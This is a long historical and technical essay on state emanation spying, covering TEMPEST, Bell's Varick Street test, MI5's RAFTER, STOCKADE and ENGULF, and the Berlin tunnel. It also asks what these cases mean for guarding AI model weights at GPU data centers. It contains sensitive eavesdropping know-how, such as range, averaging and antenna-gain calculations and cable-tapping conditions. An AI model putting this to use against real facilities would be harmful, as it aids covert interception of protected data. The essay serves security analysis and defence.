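# Close access in state emanation spying and what it means for AI data centers

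## What is an emanation operation, and what kinds of access can it need?

An emanation operation is an attempt to find out what a machine is processing from the energy it gives off. Electrical equipment releases energy as radio waves, stray current on its cables, sound, light and heat, and some of that energy varies with the data inside. An unintended signal that reveals the data is called a compromising emanation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, and people now also use the word for the protective standards. NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history written in 1972 and partly released in 2007, traces the discovery to a Bell laboratory during the Second World War. A researcher testing a cipher machine noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the lab showed a spike each time the machine stepped,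 and found that the spikes revealed the message. Bell's engineers then did the same to a working military cipher center from a building across Varick Street in New York.

Official interest has recently revived. Jaikaran and Benson (2026) reviewed the unclassified record for the Congressional Research Service in *Background on TEMPEST*. In March, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) sent a letter asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to look into the threat for the first time since 1986.

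### How a machine gives its data away

Digital equipment works by switching currents on and off, and each switch makes the conductor emit a brief electromagnetic impulse, as the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn explains in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*. An impulse that lasts a billionth of a second spreads most of its energy over the radio spectrum from zero to about one gigahertz, so an eavesdropper can tune to any part of that range that broadcasters and telephones leave quiet. A single impulse carries little information, so the eavesdropper recovers the data from the timing and strength of many impulses.

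For example, old teleprinters represented each character by five on-or-off elements, with a relay for each element. According to Crypto Museum's *TEMPEST*, the five relays in the equipment that Bell tested did not operate at the same time, so anyone watching the spikes they produced could work out the character. By 1955 American engineers had modified their machines so that all the relays moved together and each character produced one spike. The size of the spike still varied with the character, and NSA analysts could read it quickly.

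A modern chip leaks by the same principle on a much smaller scale. Kuhn (2003) points out in *Compromising emanations* that a processor's supply current shows, at each clock tick, roughly how many of its logic gates have just changed state. That number depends on both the instruction and the values in memory it uses.

The same switching produces several kinds of signal. Impulses radiate as radio waves and also cross into nearby metal such as telephone wires, power lines and water pipes. Every current has a magnetic field around it. A changing load makes the supply voltage rise and fall. NSA's engineers found that the voltage on the power lines of rotor cipher machines fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. Relays and keys also make audible sounds. Crypto Museum also lists seismic and optical signals, which brings the total to seven recognized kinds.

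Emanation spying is useful because it can bypass encryption. A cipher protects a message as it travels between machines, but the sending machine must have the plaintext in order to encipher it. A listener who picks up an emanation of that plaintext can read the message however strong the cipher is. Kuhn retells an example from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of the former MI5 scientist Peter Wright. In 1960, British codebreakers tried and failed to break the French diplomatic cipher. British scientists then found the plaintext as a faint second signal on the telex cable that ran out of the French embassy in London.

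A leaked key does more damage than a leaked message, because whoever holds the key can read all the traffic it protects without listening at the machine again. NSA's history calls this the worst thing that could happen to American communications security. Keys are also short, and in the late 1990s Kocher, Jaffe and Jun recovered bits of a cipher key by comparing known messages with traces of a device's supply current. A trace is one recording of a device's emission or power draw during one computation. Encryption protects data in storage and in transit against this kind of listening, as Jaikaran and Benson note, and methods exist for computing on data that stays encrypted. Those methods require much more computation, so ordinary processors decrypt data before computing on it.

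### Distance, noise and decibels

In the near field, the region typically less than a wavelength from a source, the electric and magnetic fields have not yet formed a traveling wave, and signals weaken very fast with distance. Beyond it is the far field, where the two fields travel together as an ordinary radio wave. Power there falls with the square of the distance, so an antenna twice as far away collects a quarter as much. The boundary between the regions depends on the frequency. The wavelength is 30 centimeters at one gigahertz, 3 meters at 100 megahertz and 300 meters at one megahertz. Researchers who read smartcards through their magnetic fields placed sensors right above the chip. An antenna across a street depends on the signal's higher-frequency components, which become a radio wave long before they reach it.

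Signal powers vary over so many orders of magnitude that engineers compare them on a logarithmic scale. A power ratio in decibels (dB) is ten times its base-10 logarithm, so 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times. In the far field, doubling the distance reduces the received power by 6 dB. Whether an emanation is useful depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else the receiver picks up. A ratio of 0 dB means the two powers are equal.

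A listener can pick up a weaker signal if it repeats. A computer of the kind Kuhn tested sends the same picture to its screen 60 to 85 times a second. Adding up successive pictures strengthens the text, while unrelated noise tends to cancel. In one test Kuhn averaged twelve pictures, which can improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to twelve times, or 10.8 dB. In open air, that is enough to listen from about three and a half times as far away. Averaging doesn't work for a message that someone types only once. Fast data is also harder to receive because it needs a wider band. To separate two impulses a tenth of a microsecond apart, a receiver needs at least 10 megahertz of spectrum, and the wider the band, the harder it is to find one with no transmitter in it.

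Wiring can matter as much as distance. When a current runs out along one wire of a pair and back along the other, the two fields almost cancel. The fields of a stray current that runs the same way along both wires don't cancel. At 100 megahertz, with wires one millimeter apart, Kuhn's formulas give the stray current a field about 950 times as strong as that of an equal current that returns along the other wire, or almost 60 dB more power. A cable can therefore act as an antenna for a machine whose own circuits emit fairly little.

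### Four access conditions

Close access requires a person or device at or near the target. The documented cases involve four conditions: proximity, an implant, illumination and a conducted path.

Proximity means having a listening post within range of the emanation, without planting anything. According to NSA's history, emanations can in some cases be picked up through open space from half a mile away or more. The usual defense is a control zone, an area around the facility that its owner patrols so that nobody can listen from within it.

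An implant is a device hidden in the target's equipment or building to collect or send out information, like the ones Soviet intelligence put into typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. Exploiting the sound a machine makes usually requires an implant. NSA found this sound hard to exploit from outside the room unless a directional microphone had a clear line to the equipment. A microphone hidden inside the room could pick it up well enough, even if whoever planted the microphone only wanted to hear conversations.

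Illumination means aiming a radio signal at the target so that the reflection carries information back. This may work using only the target's own parts. *InjectEave* (2026) reports on work at two Hong Kong universities in which a directional antenna sends a steady signal toward an electronic device. Components in the device alter the signal in step with the audio they handle, and the attached cables radiate the altered signal back out. The researchers eavesdropped on headphones this way, from 30 meters according to TechSpot's *Researchers found a way to eavesdrop on headphones from 30 meters away* (2026). If the target's parts do not respond well enough, a spy can plant a retro-reflector, an implant that sends no signal of its own but alters the reflection of an outside beam.

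A conducted path is a wire, pipe or other conductor that carries a compromising signal out of the facility. According to an NSA history, the signal may travel a mile or more this way, which is farther than the range the history gives for radio. The spy still has to get to the conductor, but can do so well beyond the fence.

One operation can need several kinds of access. The British needed access to the embassy's cable and a room in the nearby Hyde Park Hotel to work on the signal. A retro-reflector needs someone to install it and then someone within range to aim the beam. An implant with a small radio needs a receiver in the neighborhood. This helps the defender, because removing any one necessary condition stops that operation, though it does nothing against operations that don't depend on that condition.

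### Leaking and sending

A second distinction, between side channels and covert channels, is independent of the four conditions. In a side channel, an observer infers data from a physical effect of the computing, without help from anything inside the target. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions as effects an attacker can use. A covert channel is a hidden path over which a program or device inside the target deliberately sends data out. NIST's *covert channel* entry requires "two cooperating entities". That wording covers channels within a system, but researchers also apply the term to channels that lead out of one. For instance, *SPECTER* (2026) describes malware that already has administrator rights on a computer with no network connection and signals to a receiver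 outside by varying the power on a USB port.

An eavesdropper on a side channel gets whatever the machine happens to process, at the machine's pace and mixed with everything else it is doing. A sender inside the machine can choose which file to send, transmit it slowly, repeat it and add error-correcting codes. Kuhn expects such measures to make reception much simpler than with accidental emissions. But somebody has to get the sender in, and the defender can then find it.

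Some operations are hard to assign to one kind of channel. Illumination without an implant is a side channel that the attacker provokes. NSA has a separate name, TEAPOT, for the study of emanations that are "hostilely induced or provoked". A microphone in a cipher room uses both kinds of channel, because it collects the noise that the machine leaks and the attacker then needs a hidden way to get the recording out.

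### Model weights and the GPU campus

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without its developer. A large current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has published, so their size is public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes at sixteen bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading models.

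The weights are far larger than the older targets. Even the four-bit version holds as much data as about 44 billion 256-bit cipher keys. But the weights stay fixed and the chips use the same stored numbers repeatedly, so the repetition that helps an eavesdropper on a video screen is also present here, at least in principle.

The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A GPU campus is a guarded site with one or more data center buildings full of GPUs, along with their power and cooling. The largest hold hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Jaikaran and Benson suggest that the design of data centers incidentally gives them some protection, because many machines running at once mask one another's emissions and the buildings stand at a distance and are physically hardened. This is plausible, but their memo includes no measurements.

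### How good is the record?

The evidence is of four kinds. Declassified official histories are the best source for what an agency knew and when, though the agency chooses what to release. In NSA's history, almost all the text under the headings "Seismics" and "Flooding" is still redacted. The lectures of Boak (1973), which David Boak first gave to NSA trainees in 1966, came out in a censored version in 2008 and a fuller one in 2015, as Cryptosmith's *NSA re-releases Boak’s Lectures* (2015) describes, so a single appeal can change the public record. Memoirs such as Wright's describe operations that no official paper confirms, and they rest on one person's memory. Leaked documents, such as the catalog of NSA surveillance devices that *Der Spiegel* published in 2013, are good evidence that equipment existed but weak evidence of what anyone achieved with it. Laboratory tests are the only kind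 of evidence that outsiders can repeat, but they establish only that a signal is present under stated conditions, not that an operation would work. Kuhn calls most of the demonstrations in the 2003 report laboratory simulations, and says the equipment lacked the portability, real-time processing and antenna gain that covert use would require. Jaikaran and Benson say that the equipment is easy to buy today, but that much less is known about the skill a real attack takes.

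A comparison can include only operations that someone discovered, leaked or declassified, and these are unlikely to be a fair sample. The most successful operations are probably the most likely to have stayed secret, and recent ones the most likely to still be classified. Discovery also depends partly on luck, as in 1962, when an American officer in Japan happened to notice a hidden antenna near a small US cipher center. By the next day it had disappeared.

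## How close did listeners have to be when they planted nothing?

The Varick Street test gives the clearest figures, because the listeners and the target were on the same side. Bell had sold the US military a mixing device called the 131-B2, which enciphered a teleprinter message by combining each character with a character of key. When Bell's laboratory noticed the spikes, the company warned the Army's Signal Corps. Officers there doubted that anyone could use such small signals in the field and demanded proof. According to NSA's history, Bell's engineers then set up in a building across the street, about 80 feet (24 meters) from the Signal Corps cipher center, and recorded for about an hour. Three or four hours later they produced about 75 percent of the plaintext the center had been processing.

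Someone who has three-quarters of a message in ordinary English can usually guess most of the rest. But the engineers had advantages that a spy would lack. Their company had sold the machine, they knew which building it was in, and they did not have to hide from the Army. According to NSA's history, others have also rarely matched their speed.

Bell's first remedy was a modified mixer with shielding and filters. It had to enclose the machine almost completely, so the machine ran hot and was hard to repair, and the Signal Corps rejected the design. The Corps instead advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centers. That zone reached only about 50 feet from its middle, so the room where Bell had read the traffic would have been outside it.

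### The 200-foot zone and the ten teletypes

After the war people forgot the problem, until the CIA found it again in 1951, this time on a signal cable. In about 1953 the Armed Forces Security Agency, NSA's predecessor, gave signals intelligence stations a choice. The stations could control a zone of 200 feet in all directions around the cipher center, run at least ten teletypes at once, or get a waiver.

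Boak calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary" in *HISTORY COMSEC*, the text of his lectures. He explains that it was the largest zone most stations could reasonably manage. The agency knew that, with the instruments of the time, listening from that distance was much harder than from nearby, but it had no evidence that listening became impractical there.

Running ten teletypes at once is a form of masking, hiding a signal among others so that a listener cannot pick it out. It adds little expense if a station already has the machines. But Boak told his trainees that five machines of the same model might radiate at different frequencies and strengths, which would give a listener a way to separate them.

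NSA found another weakness in a test at the Naval Security Station in Washington. A crew in a van fitted out as a mobile laboratory drove slowly away from a building where dozens of machines were running. Near the building they received a jumble of signals. At about 600 feet most of these had disappeared, including weaker ones that might have masked the signal from a tape-punching typewriter called a Justowriter. The crew could still read that machine, and they estimated that its signal would carry several blocks further.

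How close listeners had to be depended heavily on the machine. The Flexowriter, an automatic typewriter, belonged to the class of equipment with the strongest radio emissions of any in wide use for secret work. Boak reports field tests in which it could be read from as far as 3,200 feet, and typically from beyond 1,000 feet, even in very noisy electrical surroundings. NSA's statement that emanations can travel half a mile or more through space applies to machines like this. Ordinary teletypes without special protection were hard to exploit much beyond 200 feet. If the receiver and the noise are the same, a machine readable from 16 times as far away must emit about 24 dB more strongly, or roughly 250 times the power.

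The listening range also fell sharply when engineers changed the circuits. In 1956 a Navy laboratory found a way to switch the critical parts of a cipher machine at one or two volts instead of 60 or 120. Components that a listener could in theory have exploited from about half a mile became undetectable beyond 20 feet.

The rules for the Flexowriter followed the same pattern as the earlier ones. The government committee in charge recommended against using existing machines for classified work overseas. In the United States, it would allow them for material marked Confidential, the lowest level of classification, if the owner controlled a zone of 400 feet, an eighth of the greatest distance at which testers had read a Flexowriter.

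### The antennas in Japan

In 1962, an officer was making a routine inspection of the 200-foot zone around his cipher center. A hospital controlled by the Japanese government stood across the street, about a hundred feet away. He saw a dipole, a simple antenna with two arms, carefully concealed under the eaves of the hospital's carport. Its wires ran through a cinderblock wall into the building. The hospital's roof was crowded with television antennas pointing toward Tokyo, except for one that pointed straight at the cipher center. American counterintelligence officers tried to watch the carport overnight, but the dipole was gone the next day.

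This is good evidence that someone tried to listen, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. The Americans never got to examine the dipole, and NSA's account identifies neither its owner nor any message that leaked. The case also shows that the Americans couldn't control everything within the 200-foot zone. The hospital was well inside it but belonged to another government, so the officer could look at the building from the street without being able to stop anyone from putting an antenna on it.

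Boak thought that a few American installations, but very few, were probably under attack at the time. NSA's own attempts to recover information from US sites under field conditions suggested to him that any hostile success was "fragmentary, achieved at great cost" and usually risky. He believed that a foreign service had easier options, such as stealing keys, recruiting insiders or collecting the many messages that Americans still sent unenciphered. He expected attackers to turn to emanations as those options closed, and said that NSA's own eavesdroppers were already doing so to a modest extent. His evidence, too, excluded any operation that was never discovered.

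### RAFTER, which found receivers

The British security service MI5 used emanations to find the radios on which Soviet agents in Britain received their instructions. The University of Warwick's *Peter Wright and MI5 begin "Operation Rafter"* dates the start of the operation, called Rafter, to the spring of 1958. A person who only listens to a radio sends nothing, but most receivers leak some of the steady radio tone that a circuit called the local oscillator generates for tuning.

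The leaked tone also reveals which station the receiver is tuned to. In a typical receiver of the period, the oscillator ran 455 kilohertz above the frequency the owner wanted to hear, so a tone at 7.455 megahertz would suggest that somebody was listening at 7.000 megahertz. Wright recalls in *Spycatcher* that MI5 discovered this by accident while testing whether it could detect receivers in the Soviet embassy in London. A strong transmission from a passing MI5 car audibly changed the signal, which meant the embassy was listening to MI5's own radio traffic. MI5 could then send test transmissions and check for the same change.

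At least one other claim in Wright's book is doubtful. He wrote that the Americans could not explain a Soviet bug found in 1952. Crypto Museum's *Peter Wright* cites FBI documents that contradict this, although the Americans may have kept what they knew from him.

RAFTER detected a receiver and revealed its rough position and tuning, but it did not recover any message from the receiver's emissions. Detecting a steady tone is much easier than reading text, because the tone fits into a very narrow band and the listener can filter out almost everything else. If noise is spread evenly across frequencies, a listening receiver with a bandwidth of one kilohertz takes in 40 dB less of it than one with a bandwidth of 10 megahertz.

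Even so, the results were poor. Cars, household radios and televisions interfered with the search, and thousands of innocent receivers leaked the same kind of tone. MI5 began with vans and then used Royal Air Force aircraft. A review of intelligence costs ended the flights in 1963 because they produced little and were becoming more expensive.

### Van Eck's television

Until the 1980s, outsiders assumed that only specialists with very sophisticated equipment could spy this way. Wim van Eck, who worked at a laboratory of the Dutch state telephone company, showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* (1985) that an ordinary television could be enough. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) credits him with the first unclassified research paper on emanations.

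Van Eck targeted cathode-ray displays, which draw a picture line by line with a beam of electrons. The display amplifies its video signal to several hundred volts before sending it to the tube, so that signal is usually the strongest source of broadband emission in the machine. The emission closely resembles a television broadcast, but it lacks the timing pulses that mark where each line and picture begins, so the image drifts across the television screen. Van Eck supplied the timing with an add-on circuit that cost about $15.

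Van Eck got a clear picture with a plain dipole antenna from about 50 meters when the display had a plastic case, and from about 10 meters when the case was metal. The better-known figures of about 1 kilometer and 200 meters are estimates, each 20 times the measured distance. In open air, the signal at 20 times the distance is 26 dB weaker. Van Eck counts on recovering at least 10 dB with a directional antenna and up to 3 dB from helpful reflections. The remaining 13 dB or so would have to come from tuning to the frequencies where the displays radiated most strongly, which lay between the television broadcast bands. He measured resonances up to 15 dB above the neighboring frequencies, so the estimate is reasonable for a good receiver. But television sets of the time could not tune between the bands, and he does not report receiving a picture at 1 kilometer.

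Van Eck also tried the method outside the laboratory. From a car park, his team photographed the text of a word processor in the building next to it. In February 1985 they drove a van with a 10-meter mast around London with the BBC and picked up displays inside buildings. He published neither the distances nor the text from London, so that test is hard to compare with the measured ranges. Reception also happened by accident. The Dutch radio authorities had complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

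Van Eck's group found masking less effective than the American rule had implied. Putting many terminals in one room gave no real protection, because each terminal has its own resonances, even when two are of the same type, and an eavesdropper can tune to a frequency where one of them dominates. Van Eck gives no figures, and a room of terminals is far smaller than a data center. Still, the finding counts against Jaikaran and Benson's suggestion that the many similar machines in a data center mask one another's signals. Tests on GPUs would be needed to settle the question.

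### What distance costs

These ranges come from different machines and receivers, so they don't show the effect of distance alone. Kuhn's *Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* proposes estimating a listener's signal-to-noise ratio from the strength of the emission, the losses on the way and the gains from better equipment. In free space, the added loss in decibels is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two distances. Moving from 24 meters, the width of the gap at Varick Street, to 500 meters multiplies the distance by about 21 and adds about 26 dB of loss, so the listener receives around one four-hundredth of the power.

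The other figures below are Kuhn's, or follow from his formula for averaging.

| Change | Effect on the listener's signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Moving from 24 to 500 meters in free space | −26 dB |
| One wall of 200-millimeter concrete block | −7 dB |
| A building, at 30 to 300 megahertz | mostly −5 to −45 dB |
| An array of six directional antennas instead of one with no directional gain | +16 dB |
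| Averaging 10 repetitions of the signal | +10 dB |
| Averaging 1,000 repetitions | +30 dB |

The antenna array in the table measures about 1.3 by 1.1 by 0.4 meters, small enough to hide behind a window or in a suitable vehicle. The array and ten repetitions of the signal together make up for the 26 dB lost by moving back from 24 to 500 meters. So in open air, that distance is not much of an obstacle to reading a signal that repeats, like the picture on a screen. A teleprinter message is sent only once, so the array alone leaves the listener 10 dB short, or 17 dB short with a single concrete wall in the way. Whether Bell's engineers could have read the Varick Street traffic from 500 meters depends on how much signal they had to spare at 24 meters, and NSA's history has no figure for that.

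The signal loss from walls is the hardest part of the calculation to predict. Because buildings vary so much, Kuhn recommends that protection standards assume walls weaken the signal by only about 5 dB. Field strength can also change by 20 dB within a meter indoors, so a listener may gain a lot by moving the antenna slightly. But signals can fade faster with distance indoors than in free space, where they lose 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance. One model for offices at 900 megahertz gives a loss of 33 dB. In his own test, Kuhn averaged twelve pictures and read a laptop's text from 10 meters away through three plasterboard walls, using an antenna with no directional gain.

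### A place to listen from

All of these listeners had a place to work where nobody stopped them. Bell had a room across the street, with the Army's agreement. MI5 worked in its own country, with its own vans and the air force's planes. Whoever hid the dipole in Japan could use a government hospital, which suggests that the host state either took part or failed to notice. Van Eck's team had only a public street in London, where they worked in broad daylight while many people watched, and nobody asked what they were doing.

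A spy without such a place had a much harder job. Boak called getting secretly established near an American installation "extremely difficult and often dangerous". The equipment also had to be small and portable, so its receivers were less sensitive and its recordings worse than a laboratory's. This partly explains why NSA, working from its own van on its own site, measured distances so much longer than the few hundred feet or less that Boak considered likely for a real attack.

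Listeners can also stay close by ship. Boak mentions a Soviet intelligence trawler that had waited for many months just off Guam, which was full of American bomber and naval communications. American teams surveyed the signals around the island. Boak asked whether the ship was collecting only plain-language radio traffic or emanations as well, but he did not have an answer.

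## When did a cable or power line carry the secret out?

When a wire carries the secret out of the building, a listener can tap it anywhere along its route, including stretches that the target's guards never visit. The listener then doesn't need a room across the street or a ship offshore.

### How a signal gets onto a wire

Some wires connect directly to the machine. A teleprinter's signal line carries its output to the distant station, and the spikes from its relays travel along the same line. The power wiring has some resistance, so the voltage dips whenever the machine draws more current. If a relay draws an extra tenth of an ampere through half an ohm of wiring, the voltage falls by a twentieth of a volt, and the dip also appears at other outlets on that circuit.

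A telephone line can pick up the signal without touching the machine. A changing voltage on one wire pushes charge back and forth on a wire beside it, and a changing current induces a voltage there through its magnetic field. Both effects are stronger when the change is faster and when the wires run side by side over a greater distance, so sharp relay spikes cross over more easily than slow teleprinter pulses. Metal water pipes pick up signals the same way. Builders also commonly used them as the electrical ground, so a machine's stray current could flow directly into them.

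A signal on a wire fades less with distance than a radio signal in free space because the wire guides the energy along its length and keeps it from spreading out. The wire's resistance and insulation weaken the signal by roughly the same number of decibels in each kilometer. If a line loses 3 dB per kilometer, the signal on it loses about 5 dB between 10 meters and a mile from the machine, while a radio signal in free space loses 44 dB.

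Fast signals benefit less, because the loss on an ordinary cable rises with frequency. At 30 dB per kilometer, a signal loses 48 dB over the same mile, which is more than it would lose in open air. Conductors are most useful to a listener when the signal is slow, as it was with teleprinters and rotor machines. A signal that has crossed over from a neighboring wire also starts out weak, and noise from everything else on the line makes it harder to pick out.

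This may be why the ranges in NSA's history, half a mile or more through space and a mile or more along a conductor, differ by less than the calculation suggests. Both figures are rough, and neither is tied to a specific machine or type of line.

### The CIA's quarter mile, and the filters

The 131-B2 mixer is a better comparison because engineers read the same model both ways. Bell had read it through the air from about 80 feet. In 1951, while experimenting with the mixer, the CIA read plaintext about a quarter of a mile down the signal line, more than 16 times as far. In free space, that much extra distance would weaken the signal by 24 dB. Neither distance is a measured maximum, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

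A leak through the signal line was awkward to deal with because a station can move a telephone out of the cipher room, but it needs the signal line to send enciphered messages. Engineers built filters for the signal lines and power lines and installed them immediately. These filters pass the frequencies the line needs and block the others. Relay spikes are much shorter than teleprinter pulses, so much of their energy lies at frequencies the message doesn't use. According to NSA, the filters worked fairly well against the conducted signals, but the radio emissions continued as before.

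Rotor machines were harder to fix. They encipher each letter by passing a current through a set of wired wheels, some of which turn between letters. The number that turn depends on the machine's secret settings, and voltage changes reveal that number. NSA called these changes power line modulation. If one to eight wheels can turn, each count gives a listener at most three bits of information. That is very little, but the listener gets a new count with every letter of a long message.

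A filter probably can't do much about a fluctuation that repeats a few times a second, because that is very close to the frequency of the supply current, which the filter has to let through. NSA's engineers experimented with different batteries and with motor-generators, in which a motor on the outside supply turns a generator that feeds the machine, with no wire between them. They also tried replacing electrical parts with hydraulic ones but gave up. In 1955, they still had no very successful solution.

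### The French embassy's telex cable

These were American tests of American machines. The clearest reported case of one state using a conducted signal to spy on another is STOCKADE, in which MI5 and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found plaintext on the French embassy's telex cable. According to Wright's *Spycatcher*, they tapped the cable outside the embassy.

The Post Office ran Britain's telephone and telegraph network, so the government that was listening also controlled the cable once it left the French embassy. According to Crypto Museum, Post Office engineers were already working with MI5 in 1949. Nobody had to enter the building, and the French couldn't inspect the whole line.

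Crypto Museum says the British read the French embassy's traffic from 1960 to 1963, which would mean they kept their access for about three years. Anderson points out in the *Literary Review* that Britain was first considering joining the European Economic Community at the time, so the French messages would have been very valuable.

The story seems to depend entirely on Wright. Crypto Museum's reference list includes his memoir but no official record of the operation, and Anderson's brief summary matches Wright's version. Robarge (2025), reviewing Tim Tate's *To Catch a Spy*, describes a British government campaign from 1985 to 1991 to prevent publication and even public discussion of the memoir. According to The National Archives' *The Spycatcher Affair*, the memoir discussed MI5's techniques at length. The campaign is weak evidence for any one of Wright's stories, because a government may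 want to silence a former officer whether or not all of his stories are true.

The CIA's 1951 result is better support. It shows that a cipher device of the period could put readable plaintext on its signal line, and that a listener could recover it hundreds of meters away. This makes STOCKADE technically believable, but it doesn't confirm the dates or the claim that the British read the traffic for years.

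### Did the Berlin tunnel pick up an echo?

A much larger operation may have used the same effect. In 1954 and 1955, the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, dug a tunnel from the American sector of Berlin to three buried cables that Soviet forces used. They recorded telephone and telegraph traffic from May 1955 until April 1956. Historians agree that the cables were tapped but disagree about whether the CIA read enciphered telegraph messages from a faint echo of the plaintext on the line.

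Invention & Technology's *The Berlin Spy Tunnel Affair* describes how Carl Nelson of the CIA's communications office discovered that American cipher machines sent a brief echo of the original message along with the enciphered one. The United States replaced its machines, and Nelson then found the same fault in Soviet equipment. The Americans reportedly kept this from the British.

NSA historian David Hatch supports much of this account in *The Berlin Tunnel*, which the agency released in 2012. He writes that a CIA scientist found a flaw in a Soviet teleprinter system that made its encrypted traffic readable, though he does not call the flaw an echo.

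Hatch also uses the flaw to explain why the Soviets let the tunnel operate. George Blake, an MI6 officer spying for them, had told them about the tunnel before digging began, but Hatch thinks nobody had told Blake about the flaw. The Soviets became more careful on the telephone but didn't change how they used their teleprinters. As a result, Hatch writes, the telephone calls were mostly routine, while the teleprinter traffic produced high-quality intelligence.

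Gary Keeley of the CIA's History Staff wrote in a 2020 book review that the echo "never happened". He agrees with *Battleground Berlin* (1997), co-written by David Murphy, a former CIA officer, and Sergei Kondrashev, who had been Blake's KGB handler. Keeley explains the Soviets' behavior without a secret flaw. He argues that exposing the tunnel early would have cast suspicion on Blake, and that the Soviets underestimated how much the taps would reveal. However, he cites no document that rules out a flaw.

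CIA's *The Berlin Tunnel Operation 1952-1956* (1968), an internal history, can be used to support both Nelson's story and the reading of the 131-B2. Its author recalls that in the late 1940s, while working to secure the agency's own messages, the communications office became aware of "a principle" it could apply to foreign communications. The released account of the planning does not name the principle, but a leak in American cipher equipment is the kind of thing such work would uncover.

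By mid-1953 the office could also recover text from tape recordings of a Soviet line. The first text was a student typist's practice on the home keys. This success doesn't establish that there was an echo, because even unenciphered telegraph pulses have to be turned back into letters. The tunnel later yielded both plain and encrypted traffic, and the CIA's totals don't separate the two.

The same history's claim that Blake knew all aspects of the tunnel from the earliest planning counts against Hatch. If that is literally true, the Soviets should have learned about the flaw and fixed it. But the history may be based on incomplete information, because Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had ordered that people put as little as possible in writing.

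The narrowness of the tapped channels is another reason to doubt an echo like the one in the 131-B2. According to Hatch, each tapped circuit carried 18 channels. If these were teleprinter channels sharing an ordinary telephone circuit about 3,000 hertz wide, each had less than 170 hertz. A channel that narrow can carry teleprinter pulses but would remove almost all of a sharp spike. A slower trace of the plaintext, such as a small shift in the timing of the pulses, could still have passed, but it would have had to travel more than 20 kilometers from the Soviet headquarters at Wünsdorf to the taps.

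Hatch and Keeley could both be right if the flaw was something other than an echo. The evidence that the Soviet equipment had some flaw is fairly good, because an official historian describes one and the CIA's history hints at one. The evidence that the flaw was a compromising emanation is much weaker, so the tunnel is not a reliable example of one.

### Getting to the wire

A listener can use a conducted path only if the conductor has no effective filter and the listener controls a point on it where the signal is still readable. The tunnel is useful evidence of what it takes to gain that control, regardless of what the CIA found on the cables.

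The British could use their own country's network in London, but the cables in Berlin ran through territory that the other side controlled. The CIA first recruited agents in the East Berlin office of the East German postal and telecommunications service, and they supplied information about the cables. From January 1953, the agency could occasionally record the main target circuit at the West Berlin post office. It kept watch there around the clock for six months and got almost two hours of recordings, mostly in pieces two or three minutes long.

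A permanent tap required a tunnel 1,476 feet (450 meters) long, under a border that guards patrolled constantly. The diggers hid about 3,000 tons of sand in the basement of a warehouse built for the purpose. Border guards could see the building, so the CIA put antennas on the roof to make it look like a poorly hidden electronic listening station. According to the CIA, the whole project cost $6.7 million. In Vienna, the British had found Soviet cables close to a house they could rent, and Invention & Technology gives the length of the tunnel there as only 70 feet.

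In an extract that CrimeReads published from *Betrayal in Berlin* (2019), Steve Vogel explains that the Soviets' most important military and intelligence traffic in Germany went over wires on poles, which patrols regularly checked for taps. The CIA chose the buried cables instead, partly because nobody could inspect them by eye.

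## When did the listener need a device inside the building?

Cipher machines and teleprinters also made a noise with every character, but wires don't carry that noise out of the building. NSA found in the 1950s that a spy usually needed a microphone in the same room to use it. Shotgun microphones and large dishes worked from hundreds of feet away if nothing blocked the path to the machine, but a single sheet of paper in front of a keyboard could spoil the recording. Inside the room, a bugged telephone would do, or one left off the hook.

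Soundproofing the room with ordinary acoustic tile helped the spy, because the tile absorbed echoes and left a cleaner recording. An echo from a wall three meters away arrives about 17 milliseconds late. A common type of American teleprinter took about 22 milliseconds to send each of the five elements in a character, so in a bare room the echo of one element arrived close to the start of the next.

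### The telephone in the Egyptian embassy

MI5 used a telephone this way in 1956, in an operation called ENGULF. The Egyptian embassy in London enciphered its messages on Hagelin machines, mechanical cipher machines that many governments used. According to Crypto Museum, ENGULF was meant to discover the machines' settings from recordings of their sound. According to Ross Anderson's *Side Channels*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, MI5 got into the embassy during the Suez crisis and modified the telephone to listen while the clerk entered the day's settings.

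On a Hagelin machine the clerk turns a row of wheels to their starting positions, and each wheel clicks as it turns. The M-209, a Hagelin model that the US Army used in the Second World War, has six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions, giving about 101 million combinations. A listener who could tell where the clerk had set the first three would have fewer than 7,000 left to try. The Egyptian model may have been different. A Hagelin key also includes the positions of small pins on the wheels, so hearing the wheels would not have revealed the whole key, but it would have saved the codebreakers a great deal of work.

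MI5 needed only a few minutes of sound a day. The embassy then sent its enciphered messages in the normal way, and the British could collect them without going near the machine.

The public evidence again comes mainly from Wright's *Spycatcher*, so the doubts about his other stories apply here too. His account is at least technically plausible, because NSA found that a bugged telephone in the same room was good enough.

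### Forty microphones and a metal grid

In 1964 the Americans discovered that Soviet intelligence had microphones throughout the US embassy in Moscow. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reported 17 working microphones in offices and apartments and said the total might reach 39. The final count was more than 40. The State Department's *Bugged Brick from U.S. Embassy Moscow* describes a microphone from the period that sat inside a brick and picked up sound from the room through a narrow hollow tube.

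Most people worried about the conversations, but NSA worried that the same microphones could have picked up the sounds of the cipher machines. Searchers had found such microphones in Prague, Budapest and Warsaw as well.

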